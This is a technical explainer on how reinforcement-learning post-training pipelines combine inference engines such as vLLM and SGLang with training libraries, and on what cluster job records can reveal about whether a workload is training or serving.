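# Training and serving software in reinforcement-learning pipelines, and what it reveals about a workload

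## Training, serving and the software each one uses

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring what it did, and adjusting it to score higher. Developers of large language models now use it heavily in post-training, which comes after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model writes many answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the result. Such a training job therefore has to generate text in bulk, and developers do this with the same programs that companies run to answer their customers. Some systems that serve customers have also begun to fine-tune models.

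Training here means computation meant to change a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Serving means running a model to answer requests from users or applications. A few years ago the two used different software, so an observer who knew which software a job had loaded could make a fair guess at its purpose.

### Three operations and what they cost

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online book on training large models, divides training into three steps. In the forward pass, tokens go through the model's layers, and the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The backward pass starts from the error in those predictions and works back through the layers to compute a gradient for every weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed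 slightly. The optimizer step then uses the gradients to update the weights.

Serving needs only the forward pass and does not change the weights. The program runs the forward pass, picks the next token from the resulting probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

There is a standard estimate of the arithmetic, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out and later work still uses. Take a dense model, meaning one in which every weight takes part in processing every token, and let N be the number of weights. In the forward pass each weight enters one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 2N operations. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows where the cost of the backward pass comes from. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to give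 y, and L is the error, the backward pass has to compute two products:

∂L/∂W = xᵀ (∂L/∂y)

∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂y) Wᵀ

The first is the gradient that the optimizer needs. The second carries the error back to the layer before. Each is as large as the forward multiplication, so the backward pass costs about 4N, and the totals are:

- generating one token: about 2N operations
- training on one token: about 2N + 4N = 6N operations

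A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 14 billion operations for each token it generates and 42 billion for each token it trains on. The optimizer step adds very little to this count because it runs once per batch, and a pre-training batch holds millions of tokens.

The estimate leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, attention takes as much compute as everything else at about 64,000 tokens in a model whose layers are about 8,000 numbers wide. *CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on a model for writing code, counts half as much compute for attention because a token looks only backwards, which would double that length. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, N has to be the number of weights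 that a token uses. Many training jobs also discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them during the backward pass, which pushes the true count above 6N.

Training and serving differ more in memory use than in arithmetic. In the usual mixed-precision setup, Hugging Face counts 2 bytes per weight for the weights, 2 for the gradients, 4 for a high-precision copy of the weights and 8 for the running averages that Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps between steps. The total is 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. For serving at the same precision, the weights take 2 bytes each, or 140 gigabytes. They fit on two 80-gigabyte GPUs (the processors that do most of this work), while the training state fills fourteen, not counting intermediate results.

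### Inference engines and training libraries

An inference engine is a program built to generate text from a model quickly, and two widely used ones are vLLM and SGLang. Most of what an engine adds to a bare forward pass concerns the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results. Generating the next token requires a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token in every layer. The engine keeps these vectors in the cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

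The cache is large, and its final size is not known in advance. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced vLLM, gives the example of OPT, a model with 13 billion weights. Each token takes 800 kilobytes of cache, so a request of 2,048 tokens takes up to 1.6 gigabytes. Earlier serving systems reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for each request, long enough for the longest answer it might produce. Most answers were shorter, and Kwon and colleagues found that only 20 to 38 percent of the cache memory in these systems held useful data. vLLM divides the cache into small blocks, allocates them as an answer grows, and records each block's location in a table, much as an operating system manages memory in pages. The recovered memory let vLLM serve two to four times as many requests per second with the same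 delay.

Batching brings a large gain because generating text for one user leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. To write each token, the GPU has to read every weight from memory, only to use it for a single multiplication and addition. If it serves fifty users at once, it can read the weights once for all of them. The more requests fit in memory together, the less time the processor spends waiting. But requests arrive at different times and end at different lengths, so a batch that waited for its slowest request would run half empty. Engines avoid this with continuous batching, which removes finished requests and adds waiting ones after every token. SGLang goes further in sharing memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, describes how SGLang organizes cached text in a tree by its opening words, so that a new request that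 begins the same way as an old one can reuse the stored part.

Training libraries such as Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and PyTorch FSDP run the backward pass, hold the gradients and the optimizer's state, and split all of this across many GPUs, since no single GPU could hold it. This is called sharding. A library may give each GPU a slice of every layer, a run of consecutive layers, or a share of the optimizer state, which the GPU exchanges with the others when they need it. Serving programs also shard large models, but they divide only the weights and the cache.

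Training and generation are limited by different parts of the hardware, which helps explain why separate groups of programmers wrote separate programs for them. Training works on text that already exists, so the GPU can process all the tokens of a passage in parallel, and its calculation speed sets the pace. Generation produces one token at a time, and its pace depends on how fast the GPU can read memory. The best way to divide a model among GPUs can also differ. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the reinforcement-learning library veRL, gives the example of a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, where training may call for cutting the model into eight parts, while generation can run faster with four copies of the model, each cut in two. General deep-learning frameworks suited training better because most of their operations expect data in one unbroken block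 of memory. That works for a training batch of known size, but Kwon and colleagues found that it works poorly for the cache used in generation, which grows and shrinks.

The division between training and serving software was always one of convenience, and it has already blurred in places. Hugging Face's *Continuous batching* reports that Transformers, the company's general-purpose library for training and running models, now has its own continuous batching.

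### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs both training and serving software in the same loop. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes the loop as four modules.

The first module sends a batch of prompts, such as math problems, to a set of vLLM workers, each holding a copy of the model. The workers generate several answers to each prompt. Each answer is a rollout. In other applications, a rollout may also include actions such as running code or calling a tool.

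Scoring comes next, and DeepSeek split it between two modules. One applies fixed rules and needs no model on a GPU. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the code against tests. The other module loads a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, and a reference model, usually an earlier version of the model in training. Each runs one forward pass over the finished rollouts. The reference model provides a baseline for measuring how far the new model has drifted, which the training objective penalizes.

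Then the scores become a training signal. DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, compares each rollout with the others written for the same prompt. If the rewards in a group are r₁ to r_G, rollout i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight were right, or all eight wrong, there would be nothing to learn from comparing them. The generator has to write several rollouts per prompt to make this comparison possible. PPO, an older method, doesn't need a group because it trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward, but this means keeping another large model in memory.

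The last module, the trainer, runs the forward and backward passes over the rollouts and updates the weights to make tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and tokens from the others less likely. It compares each token's probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that generated the rollout, and limits how much moving the two apart can improve the training objective.

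The generator still has the weights from before the update, but the next batch should come from the updated model. So the job copies the new weights into the inference engine, a step known as weight synchronization, and starts again with new prompts. Training runs repeat this loop hundreds or thousands of times.

Generation takes up most of the time in such a loop. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of sixteen open-source reinforcement-learning libraries, calculates generation time for a typical step of 64 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 512 rollouts. A 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 GPU needs about 11 minutes to generate them at 8,000 tokens per rollout, and a 32-billion-parameter model needs 3.7 hours at 32,000 tokens per rollout.

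For a model with N parameters, generating each rollout token takes about 2N operations, and training on it once takes about 6N. If the reference model is the same size, its forward pass adds another 2N, which makes generation about a fifth of the total. A step can therefore spend most of its time on generation but most of its operations on training, so what the job "mainly" does depends on the measure used.

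Sources use the word "inference" for different kinds of work. Sheng and colleagues use it for the single forward pass that scores a finished rollout, and use "generation" for writing text token by token. DeepSeek's "inference module" also does this scoring. In its survey of libraries, Hugging Face uses "inference" for generating rollouts. In policy papers, the word usually means customers' use of a finished model. A log entry reading "inference" could therefore refer to scoring or generating rollouts, which are both part of a training run, or to serving customers.

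### What a job record may list

Slurm is a program that queues jobs on a computing cluster and assigns machines to them. According to its developer, SchedMD, its accounting command can print details of each job, including its name, the resources it received, the full command that submitted it, and the path to its container image if one was requested. A container image is a packaged copy of the software a job needs. The record holds only the path, so anyone who wants to know which packages are installed has to open the image, which may well include packages that the job never uses.

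Some sites also record what a program loads when it runs, using a tool such as XALT. XALT attaches a small library to each program on the cluster to record the program's running time and the shared libraries linked into it. It can also track Python packages, which matters here because people install and call most machine-learning software from Python. Support staff use XALT to learn which software their users depend on, according to the Texas Advanced Computing Center's *XALT* page. Argonne National Laboratory runs it on its Polaris supercomputer. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *XALT* page, users there can switch it off with one command, and for jobs that spread over many processes using the MPI standard, it writes a run record for the first process only. The record therefore misses any different software that the other processes load.

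Commercial cloud companies generally see less. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that providers already hold billing data and measurements such as power use and network traffic, but that by design they typically cannot inspect a customer's code or data. A list of the software used in a cloud job will therefore often be whatever the customer declares.

A rule might require a company to report training a very large model but place no requirements on a company that only serves one. Whoever applies the rule then has to determine each job's workload type. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could help classify jobs, using the customer's own declaration as one point of reference.

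Even an honest and complete list of a job's software may not show its workload type. For example, two jobs can both run vLLM on the same model, one to answer chatbot users and the other to generate rollouts that a trainer on another set of machines will use within the hour. Both jobs run only forward passes.

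## Inference engines running inside training jobs

A single job can also load both an inference engine and a training library. In the colocated design, the two take turns on the same GPUs.

Training software can generate rollouts without an inference engine, since it can also run a forward pass. TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, still does this unless the user turns on vLLM. According to the TRL documentation page *vLLM Integration*, generation then quickly becomes a major bottleneck. Developers have worked on removing this bottleneck since at least 2023. Much of the difficulty is that the training software and the inference engine divide and store a model differently but have to fit into the same GPU memory.

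### DeepSpeed-Chat's hybrid engine

Microsoft's DeepSpeed team built an early version of the colocated design. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi et al., 2023) describes the team's system for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the rollouts. DeepSpeed already had a training library and separate tools for fast inference. The team combined them into a "hybrid engine", which switches the actor (the model being trained) back and forth between the two.

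The switch changes how the GPUs divide the model. For training, DeepSpeed uses ZeRO, in which each GPU stores a slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer state and collects the missing weights from the other GPUs just before using them. This works well in training because the GPUs process thousands of tokens after each collection. In generation, they would have to collect the weights again for every new token. The hybrid engine therefore generates with tensor parallelism, in which each GPU keeps a piece of each weight matrix, multiplies by that piece, and exchanges only the results, which are much smaller than the weights. The engine also allocates memory for the key-value cache and uses faster GPU routines written for inference.

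Yao and colleagues ran a benchmark with 256 prompt tokens and 256 generated tokens per rollout. They put generation at about 20 percent of the computation, but it could still take a large part of the time because the actor generates one token at a time. With the inference tools enabled, generation ran up to 9 times as fast as with Hugging Face's software and up to 15 times as fast as with Colossal-AI, another training system. The reinforcement-learning stage for a 13-billion-parameter model took nine hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost about $290 on Microsoft's cloud.

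Both halves of the hybrid engine came from DeepSpeed. A list of the main libraries in such a job would therefore have shown DeepSpeed, a well-known training library, and no separate inference engine, even though the job spent much of its time generating text.

### OpenRLHF and vLLM

By 2024, vLLM offered faster generation. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, combined it with DeepSpeed, which they kept for training, and Ray, which starts and coordinates processes across many machines. When they profiled a 7-billion-parameter model, generation took 80 percent of the training time. They attributed this to a shortage of memory. PPO uses four models (the actor, critic, reference model and reward model), and when all four share the same GPUs, little memory remains for generation, so the system can generate only a few answers at once.

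OpenRLHF at first avoided the problem by putting the models and vLLM on different GPUs. Hu and colleagues timed it against a version of DeepSpeed-Chat they had tuned themselves, using 1,024 prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, OpenRLHF took 471 seconds and DeepSpeed-Chat 855. vLLM explains most of that gain, since generation accounted for 327 of the 384 seconds saved. With a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, the times were 4,489 and 10,407 seconds, but generation accounted for only about a fifth of the saving. The placement of the models mattered more here, because most of the saving came from training and from scoring the rollouts, which ran faster once the models no longer had to share memory.

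### Where four systems kept the actor's weights

HybridFlow, the system that Sheng and colleagues released as veRL (the project now writes its name "verl"), put vLLM on the same GPUs as the trainer. Sheng and colleagues compared their design with DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner. The four systems handled the actor's weights in different ways:

- DeepSpeed-Chat kept the actor on one set of GPUs and divided its weights anew at each switch between training and generation.
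- OpenRLHF kept two copies on different GPUs, one in DeepSpeed and one in vLLM, and sent new weights from the trainer to the engine after each update.
- NeMo-Aligner used one copy, divided the same way for both stages. It had nothing to rearrange, but its generation was slow.
- HybridFlow used one set of GPUs and a different division for each stage, arranged so that no GPU had to store any weights twice.

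The share of a step spent sending weights to a second copy of the model depends on how long the rest of the step takes. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the trainer has to send 140 gigabytes of weights to the engine. Sheng and colleagues report that this can take up to 36.4 percent of a step when the trainer and the engine run on different GPUs. In the OpenRLHF benchmark by Hu and colleagues, it took 2.5 percent. The transfers took similar amounts of time, with 112 seconds in that benchmark and about 88 seconds in the HybridFlow tests of OpenRLHF, estimated from the saving that Sheng and colleagues report. Most of the difference in percentages is probably because Hu and colleagues kept the optimizer state in CPU memory, which is slower, and their whole step lasted 75 minutes.

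### Why generation needs fewer pieces

Generation can split a model into fewer pieces than training does, partly because it needs less memory. The training state of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 gigabytes, too much for one 80-gigabyte GPU, but the weights alone take 14 gigabytes and fit on a single GPU.

Splitting a model into more pieces also makes generation less efficient. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs that share a model have to exchange results in every layer. Each exchange covers all the tokens in a batch during training, but only one new token per rollout during generation, when small pieces leave each GPU little arithmetic to do between exchanges. It is often better to split the model into fewer pieces and run more copies, each working on its own share of the prompts.

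Sheng and colleagues measured how generation time on 16 GPUs depends on the number of pieces the actor is cut into. They cut it into eight for training. Generation was slowest when they kept all eight pieces, as NeMo-Aligner does. Cutting a 7-billion-parameter model into two pieces instead reduced generation time by 60.3 percent, and cutting a 13-billion-parameter model into four reduced it by 36.4 percent. Using even fewer pieces didn't reduce it further. With fewer pieces, each GPU holds more of the weights, and Sheng and colleagues found that it also has to keep a larger cache.

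### The switch, step by step

One round of HybridFlow's loop goes as follows:

1. After an update, the GPUs gather the new weights from one another in small groups, until each has the larger piece that it needs for generation.
2. With the weights regrouped, each copy of the model takes its share of the prompts and generates rollouts.
3. The GPUs in each small group exchange their finished rollouts, so that all of them have the data for training.
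4. The GPUs go back to the smaller pieces they use in training.
5. Once the other models have scored the rollouts, the trainer runs its forward and backward passes and updates the weights.

HybridFlow also moves data off the GPU between stages. It copies the key-value cache to CPU memory after generation and keeps the generation weights there during training.

The paper's example splits a model across eight GPUs. It writes the split as p-t-d, where p is the number of groups of consecutive layers, t is the number of pieces each layer is cut into, and d is the number of copies of the model. Training uses 1-4-2, which keeps all the layers in one group, cuts each layer into four pieces, and makes two copies. Generation uses 1-2-2-2, which cuts each layer into only two pieces and turns each of the two training copies into two generation copies, for a total of four. Both splits use all eight GPUs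 (1 × 4 × 2 and 1 × 2 × 2 × 2).

In training, then, each GPU holds a quarter of the model, and in generation it needs a half. Let the quarters be A, B, C and D. The amount of data that has to move depends on which half each GPU receives. The usual method gives consecutive GPUs consecutive pieces. HybridFlow assigns them differently:

| GPU | Holds in training | Needs for generation, usual method | Needs for generation, HybridFlow |
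|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A and B | A and B |
| 2 | B | C and D | A and B |
| 3 | C | A and B | C and D |
| 4 | D | C and D | C and D |

GPUs 5 to 8 hold the other training copy and repeat the pattern. Under the usual method, GPUs 2 and 3 have none of the weights they need for generation, so they must fetch half of the model while keeping their old quarter for when training resumes. Under HybridFlow's method, every GPU already has half of what it needs. GPU 1 copies B from GPU 2, GPU 2 copies A from GPU 1, and GPUs 3 and 4 do the same with C and D.

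If M is the size of the model's weights, each GPU receives the following amounts:

- DeepSpeed-Chat: M × (ptd − 1) / ptd = 7/8 of M. The weights lie spread over all eight GPUs, and each GPU collects the whole model before keeping the part it needs.
- HybridFlow with the usual method: M × (pt − 1) / pt = 3/4 of M. Each GPU again collects the whole model, but it starts with a quarter.
- HybridFlow with its own method: M × (1/(p′t′) − 1/(pt)) = 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of M, where p′ and t′ are the values of p and t for generation. This is the share a GPU needs minus the share it already has.

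For the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision, this gives:

| Method | Each GPU receives | Peak memory for weights on each GPU |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 122.5 GB | 140 GB |
| HybridFlow, usual method | 105 GB | 140 GB |
| HybridFlow, own method | 35 GB | 70 GB |

An 80-gigabyte GPU can't hold 140 gigabytes, so in practice the older methods have to collect the model a few layers at a time. A real job would also need more GPUs than the example, because the model's training state takes 1,120 gigabytes and eight of these GPUs have only 640 in total. Adding GPUs to hold more copies of the model pushes DeepSpeed-Chat's share closer to the whole of M but doesn't change HybridFlow's, because its formula doesn't include d. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, HybridFlow's switching time stayed about the same as the cluster grew. It was 55.2 percent shorter than in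 the other systems on average, and up to 89.1 percent shorter for 70-billion-parameter models.

### How much faster HybridFlow ran

Sheng and colleagues report that HybridFlow processed between 1.53 and 20.57 times as many tokens per second as the systems they compared it with. They ran Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on up to 128 A100 GPUs. The smallest gain was over OpenRLHF, when training a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs with ReMax, a method that needs no critic. The largest was over NeMo-Aligner, when training with PPO.

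The high figure is a poor measure of the value of rearranging weights, because NeMo-Aligner's generator had no key-value cache and was so slow that generation took up to 81.2 percent of the step. The averages for PPO are more informative, at 3.67 times the speed of DeepSpeed-Chat, 3.25 times that of OpenRLHF and 12.52 times that of NeMo-Aligner. All the systems had to generate answers of exactly 1,024 tokens, because some of them might have lacked continuous batching. The tests therefore don't show how the systems would compare on real rollouts, which vary in length.

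Training the actor and generating with it took 58.9 percent of the step time in HybridFlow. The rest went to work such as scoring the rollouts and training the critic, which even a perfect switch between training and generation would not shorten.

Sheng and colleagues also tested where to put the other models. With equal-sized models on 16 to 64 GPUs, placing all four on the same GPUs was fastest. On larger clusters, separating them was sometimes better. For 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, the best arrangement gave 64 GPUs to the actor, 32 to the critic and 16 each to the reference and reward models. The actor still trained and generated on the same 64 GPUs.

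### Colocated training in 2026

All three open-source projects now offer colocated training, though two of them, OpenRLHF and TRL, started with separate GPUs. *Hybrid Engine*, a page in OpenRLHF's current documentation, recommends putting vLLM and all the models on the same GPUs whenever memory allows, and using separate GPUs for models of 70 billion parameters or more. Before version 0.18.0, TRL could run vLLM only as a separate server on other GPUs, as Hugging Face's *No GPU left behind* (2025) explains. TRL now uses colocation by default, running vLLM inside the trainer's process.

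The projects differ in how many inference and training engines they support. OpenRLHF pairs vLLM with DeepSpeed. TRL also relies on vLLM and accepts only versions 0.16.0 to 0.24.0. verl offers the most options. According to its *Installation* page, users can choose vLLM or SGLang for generation, and PyTorch FSDP, Megatron-LM or VeOmni for training. Its *TensorRT-LLM Backend* page describes support for NVIDIA's inference engine, and verl also supports Hugging Face's TGI engine, mostly for debugging.

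verl no longer rearranges weights in the way the HybridFlow paper describes. According to verl's *Engine Workers* page (April 2026), the developers have removed the old code for this. In a colocated job, the training library now exports the weights one matrix at a time, and verl passes them straight to the engine. The savings worked out above therefore belong to the published design and not to the current program. In exchange, the training side no longer needs to know which engine it is supplying, and verl gives this as the reason for the change in its notes on version 0.6.0: developers can add a new engine without rewriting the trainer.

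The engine inside the job has also become more like an ordinary inference server. For HybridFlow, Sheng and colleagues had to alter vLLM and replace its cache manager. verl dropped that approach in version 0.7, in January 2026, and now runs the engine as a server that receives requests one at a time, as it would from customers. The developers made the change because many rollouts now involve several turns and tool calls, and a server can fill its batches as requests come in. The change also lets them use vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM without reworking the engines' internals.

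vLLM once ran partly inside verl's training process, as it still does in TRL. In a later release, verl moved it to a process of its own and began passing the weights through CUDA IPC, a feature of NVIDIA's software that lets one process read GPU memory belonging to another. OpenRLHF can use the same method when engine and trainer share GPUs, as its developers explained on the vLLM blog. A record that lists software by process would thus show vLLM and the trainer together in a TRL job, and apart in a current verl job, even though both jobs are colocated.

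### How an engine sleeps and wakes

An inference engine normally fills most of a GPU's memory with weights and cache, and holds onto it. In a colocated job, the engine has to free that memory whenever the trainer runs. Engines now have a sleep mode that does this while the program stays alive, which avoids the delay of restarting the engine in every step.

vLLM's *Sleep Mode* page describes two main levels. At level 1, vLLM copies the weights to CPU memory and discards the key-value cache, so that it can later resume with the same model. At level 2 it discards the weights as well. That suits reinforcement learning, since the trainer is about to replace them anyway, and it saves CPU memory that the trainer may need for its own state. Sleep can free more than 90 percent of the GPU memory that a model uses. For one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 model split over four GPUs, level 2 frees 80 gibibytes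 on each GPU and keeps a backup of only 2.35 gibibytes in CPU memory.

GPU memory is tightest when the engine wakes, because the trainer's weights and the engine's weights must both be on the GPU. Suppose each copy takes 26 gigabytes and the cache takes 40. If the engine woke all at once, they would need 92 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU has. Users of verl with SGLang ran into out-of-memory errors like this, according to *Efficient RL Training*, a blog post about memory use in verl. The developers fixed this by waking the engine in stages. The job loads the trainer's weights, restores memory for the engine's weights, copies the new values across, moves the trainer's weights off the GPU, and only then restores the cache. In the example, memory use peaks at 66 gigabytes. Because the weights never go through a disk, switching from training to generation can take less than half a second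 for a 7-billion-parameter model. vLLM supports the same order, with separate commands for waking the weights and the cache.

Engines save more time by keeping their CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that can be replayed quickly. A recording refers to fixed memory addresses and would be useless if the weights were reloaded at different addresses. SGLang keeps the original addresses reserved while it releases the memory behind them, so the engine doesn't have to record its operations again after each step.

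In OpenRLHF, the training library, DeepSpeed, can move its data off the GPU while vLLM generates, and vLLM can enter sleep mode while DeepSpeed trains. The user sets how much of each GPU's memory vLLM may use. On eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, OpenRLHF suggests 60 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model and 40 percent for a 34-billion-parameter model, since larger models leave less room.

The vLLM project also recommends sleep mode for saving money by freeing a GPU between periods of serving, so its use does not prove that a job trains anything. Even with sleep mode, training and generation cannot run at the same time on the same GPUs. This is the main limit of colocation, and it is why many of the larger jobs use separate GPU pools.

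### The libraries in a colocated job

The software in a colocated job normally includes an inference engine, a training library, and a reinforcement-learning library that connects them. OpenRLHF's *Architecture Foundation* page lists Ray, vLLM, DeepSpeed, Hugging Face's Transformers, and NCCL (NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs). A TRL job that uses vLLM also includes Transformers.

In a verl job, the list of installed packages depends on which training library the user chooses. With Megatron-LM, it includes several packages made for training large models, such as Megatron-LM itself and Apex. With FSDP, the default, it doesn't include these, because FSDP is part of PyTorch, which vLLM and SGLang also need. The main packages are then verl, Ray, PyTorch, Transformers and an inference engine, all of which except verl are also common in serving. Smaller packages may still indicate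 training. For example, one of verl's installation recipes, for AMD GPUs, includes PEFT, which is used for fine-tuning, and a set of GPU routines written for training.

The choice of inference engine also affects library versions. verl installs one version of Transformers with vLLM and another with SGLang, and the training library has to work with whichever version the engine requires.

Listing the installed software for each process separately may add little, because verl's standard launch scripts give every process in a job the same packages, whether it generates rollouts or trains on them. Only a tool that records which packages each process loads could tell them apart. Even then, the loaded software would not always show what a process does, because verl uses the training library to run the reference model, which does only forward passes and never updates its weights.

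Many users start from one of verl's ready-made container images. Since version 0.6.0, the developers have built these on the release images of vLLM and SGLang and added Megatron-LM and other training packages. A Slurm record that holds only the image name "verlai/verl:vllm011.latest" would identify the reinforcement-learning library and the inference engine, but not the training software.

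## Separate rollout servers and how new weights reach them

Colocated training suits rollouts that are short and similar in length. Reasoning models and agents produce long rollouts of very uneven length, so many developers now split a training run's GPUs into two pools. An inference engine runs continuously on one pool and a trainer on the other. Finished rollouts go to the trainer through a buffer, and new weights go back to the engine.

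### Why developers split the GPUs

In a colocated job, the trainer must wait for the slowest rollout in the batch. According to Hugging Face, the answers to a single prompt may run from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and GRPO can't compare them until the whole group is finished. Continuous batching keeps the GPUs full only while there are requests left to add. Toward the end of a batch, a few long rollouts occupy GPUs that could handle many more. Agents make this worse because a rollout with tool calls may take from seconds to hours.

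The share of a step that goes to generation varies with the task. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of about 70 percent, 85 percent and, for very long outputs, more than 90 percent. In the paper's own tests, based on traces from a production service, generation's share was 49 percent, rising to 58 percent when the model reasoned at length.

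Splitting the GPUs does not speed up a step by itself. Suppose a step needs G GPU-hours of generation and T GPU-hours of training, and the job has n GPUs, of which a generate if the developer splits them. The step then takes:

- colocated: (G + T) / n hours
- separate pools: the larger of G / a and T / (n − a) hours

Assuming perfect scaling and no switching overhead, a step that runs generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs can never be shorter than a colocated step on the same total number of GPUs. With 6 GPU-hours of generation, 2 of training and 8 GPUs, a colocated step takes one hour. Giving 6 GPUs to generation and 2 to training also takes one hour, and an even split takes an hour and a half.

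Separate pools help by reducing idle time, which this calculation ignores. The engine can start on new prompts while slow rollouts finish, and the trainer can work on whatever is ready. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical measurements of reinforcement learning, reports a time saving of 25 to 50 percent in its setup, well short of the three- to fivefold speedup people often quote. Overlapping two phases can at best halve the time. If generation and training take ten minutes each and neither slows down, a 20-minute step shrinks to ten.

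With a fixed number of GPUs, though, both phases slow down, since each has only part of the hardware. *CTRL* (2026) reports that on four H100s, with two generating and two training, the GPUs were active 83 percent of the time, because the generation engine had to stop whenever it got too far ahead of the trainer. When generation and training ran on every GPU at the same time, the figure was 96 percent. This design would avoid the turn-taking that limits ordinary colocation, but it is recent, and most large runs with published details use separate pools.

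### Rollouts from older weights

When both pools run at once, the trainer updates the weights while the engine is still generating rollouts. Some rollouts therefore come from older weights, and a long one may contain tokens from several versions. *Miles v0.1* (2026), RadixArk's report on its training system, defines the staleness of a group of rollouts as the trainer's current version minus the oldest version that produced any part of the group. If the trainer is at version 12 and the group's oldest rollout began under version 9, the whole group has a staleness of 3.

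Hugging Face found three ways of handling rollouts generated with old weights, and many libraries combine them. A library can discard rollouts that are too old, or limit the buffer so that the engine cannot get far ahead. It can also keep old rollouts and weight each token by the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its probability when the engine generated it. Libraries usually cap this ratio, at 2 by default in Miles, so that a few tokens can't dominate the update. To compute the ratio, the trainer needs the log-probability of every token the engine chose, so the engine has to return them along with the text.

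Developers accept some staleness in rollout weights in exchange for speed. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a computer-operating model whose rollout weights could fall up to four updates behind the trainer's during training.

### What sixteen libraries have in common

Hugging Face's March 2026 survey of sixteen open-source libraries lists vLLM or SGLang as an inference server for all of them. It lists both for seven libraries, vLLM without SGLang for seven, and only SGLang for two. Eight of the sixteen use Ray to coordinate the processes. The table shows half of the libraries as they stood in March 2026.

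| Library | Developer | Inference engine | Training library | How weights reach the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL | Ant Group | vLLM, SGLang | FSDP2, Megatron-LM or Archon | NCCL or files |
| Atropos | Nous Research | vLLM, SGLang, OpenAI's service | PyTorch or TRL | Files, then a restart of vLLM |
| NeMo-RL | NVIDIA | vLLM, SGLang, Megatron | FSDP2 or Megatron | NCCL, CUDA IPC or HTTP |
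| open-instruct | Ai2 | vLLM | DeepSpeed | NCCL |
| PRIME-RL | Prime Intellect | vLLM | FSDP2 | Files or NCCL |
| slime | THUDM | SGLang | Megatron-LM | NCCL |
| Tunix | Google | vLLM, SGLang, JAX | JAX | Direct copy between groups of chips |
| verl | ByteDance | vLLM, SGLang | FSDP or Megatron | NCCL |

The trainer usually uses NCCL to broadcast the new weights, sending the same data to every GPU in the rollout pool. In libraries that use files, the trainer saves the weights to storage and the engine loads them from there. This is slower but doesn't need a fast link between the pools.

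Hugging Face writes that all the libraries arrived at separate pools independently, but its survey is weak evidence for that. Hugging Face looked for libraries built around asynchronous training, in which generation and training overlap, which normally requires separate pools. It left out OpenRLHF, and some of the libraries are related, since RadixArk built Miles on slime's design. The libraries' agreement on engines is better evidence, because the selection did not require them to use vLLM or SGLang.

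### How a trainer updates a running engine

Most reinforcement-learning libraries used to add their own code to vLLM for receiving weights, and much of it did the same thing. In May 2026 the vLLM project introduced a standard interface. Hao, Hegde and colleagues, in *Native RL APIs in vLLM*, divide it into four phases:

1. Initialize: before training begins, the trainer and all the inference workers open a communication channel. With NCCL, they join a shared group.
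2. Start: after a training step, vLLM prepares its workers to receive weights.
3. Update: the trainer sends the weights, all at once or in several portions, and the workers load them.
4. Finish: vLLM does any remaining processing, such as converting the weights to a lower-precision format.

Initialization happens once. The other phases repeat after every training step, or every few steps.

The engine also has to stop generating during an update, and vLLM has separate commands to pause and resume it. The pause command has three modes. "Abort" cancels all running requests, and the client has to send them again. "Wait" lets them finish, which brings back the delay from slow rollouts. "Keep", which the developers added with the new interface, freezes the requests, so the engine can start an answer with the old weights and finish it with the new ones.

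The key-value cache of a frozen request holds vectors computed with the old weights. The library can keep them or have the engine recompute the cache from the text so far. Some libraries pause for far less time. PipelineRL, another of the sixteen libraries in the survey, replaces the weights between forward passes, which takes a few milliseconds.

Pausing a large engine is harder because it may consist of many processes that have to run each forward pass together. If some stopped while others were waiting for them, the whole engine could freeze. vLLM now pauses in two stages. In the first, a process that has received the pause command starts no new work of its own but still joins the other processes' forward passes. Once every process has received the command, they all stop together.

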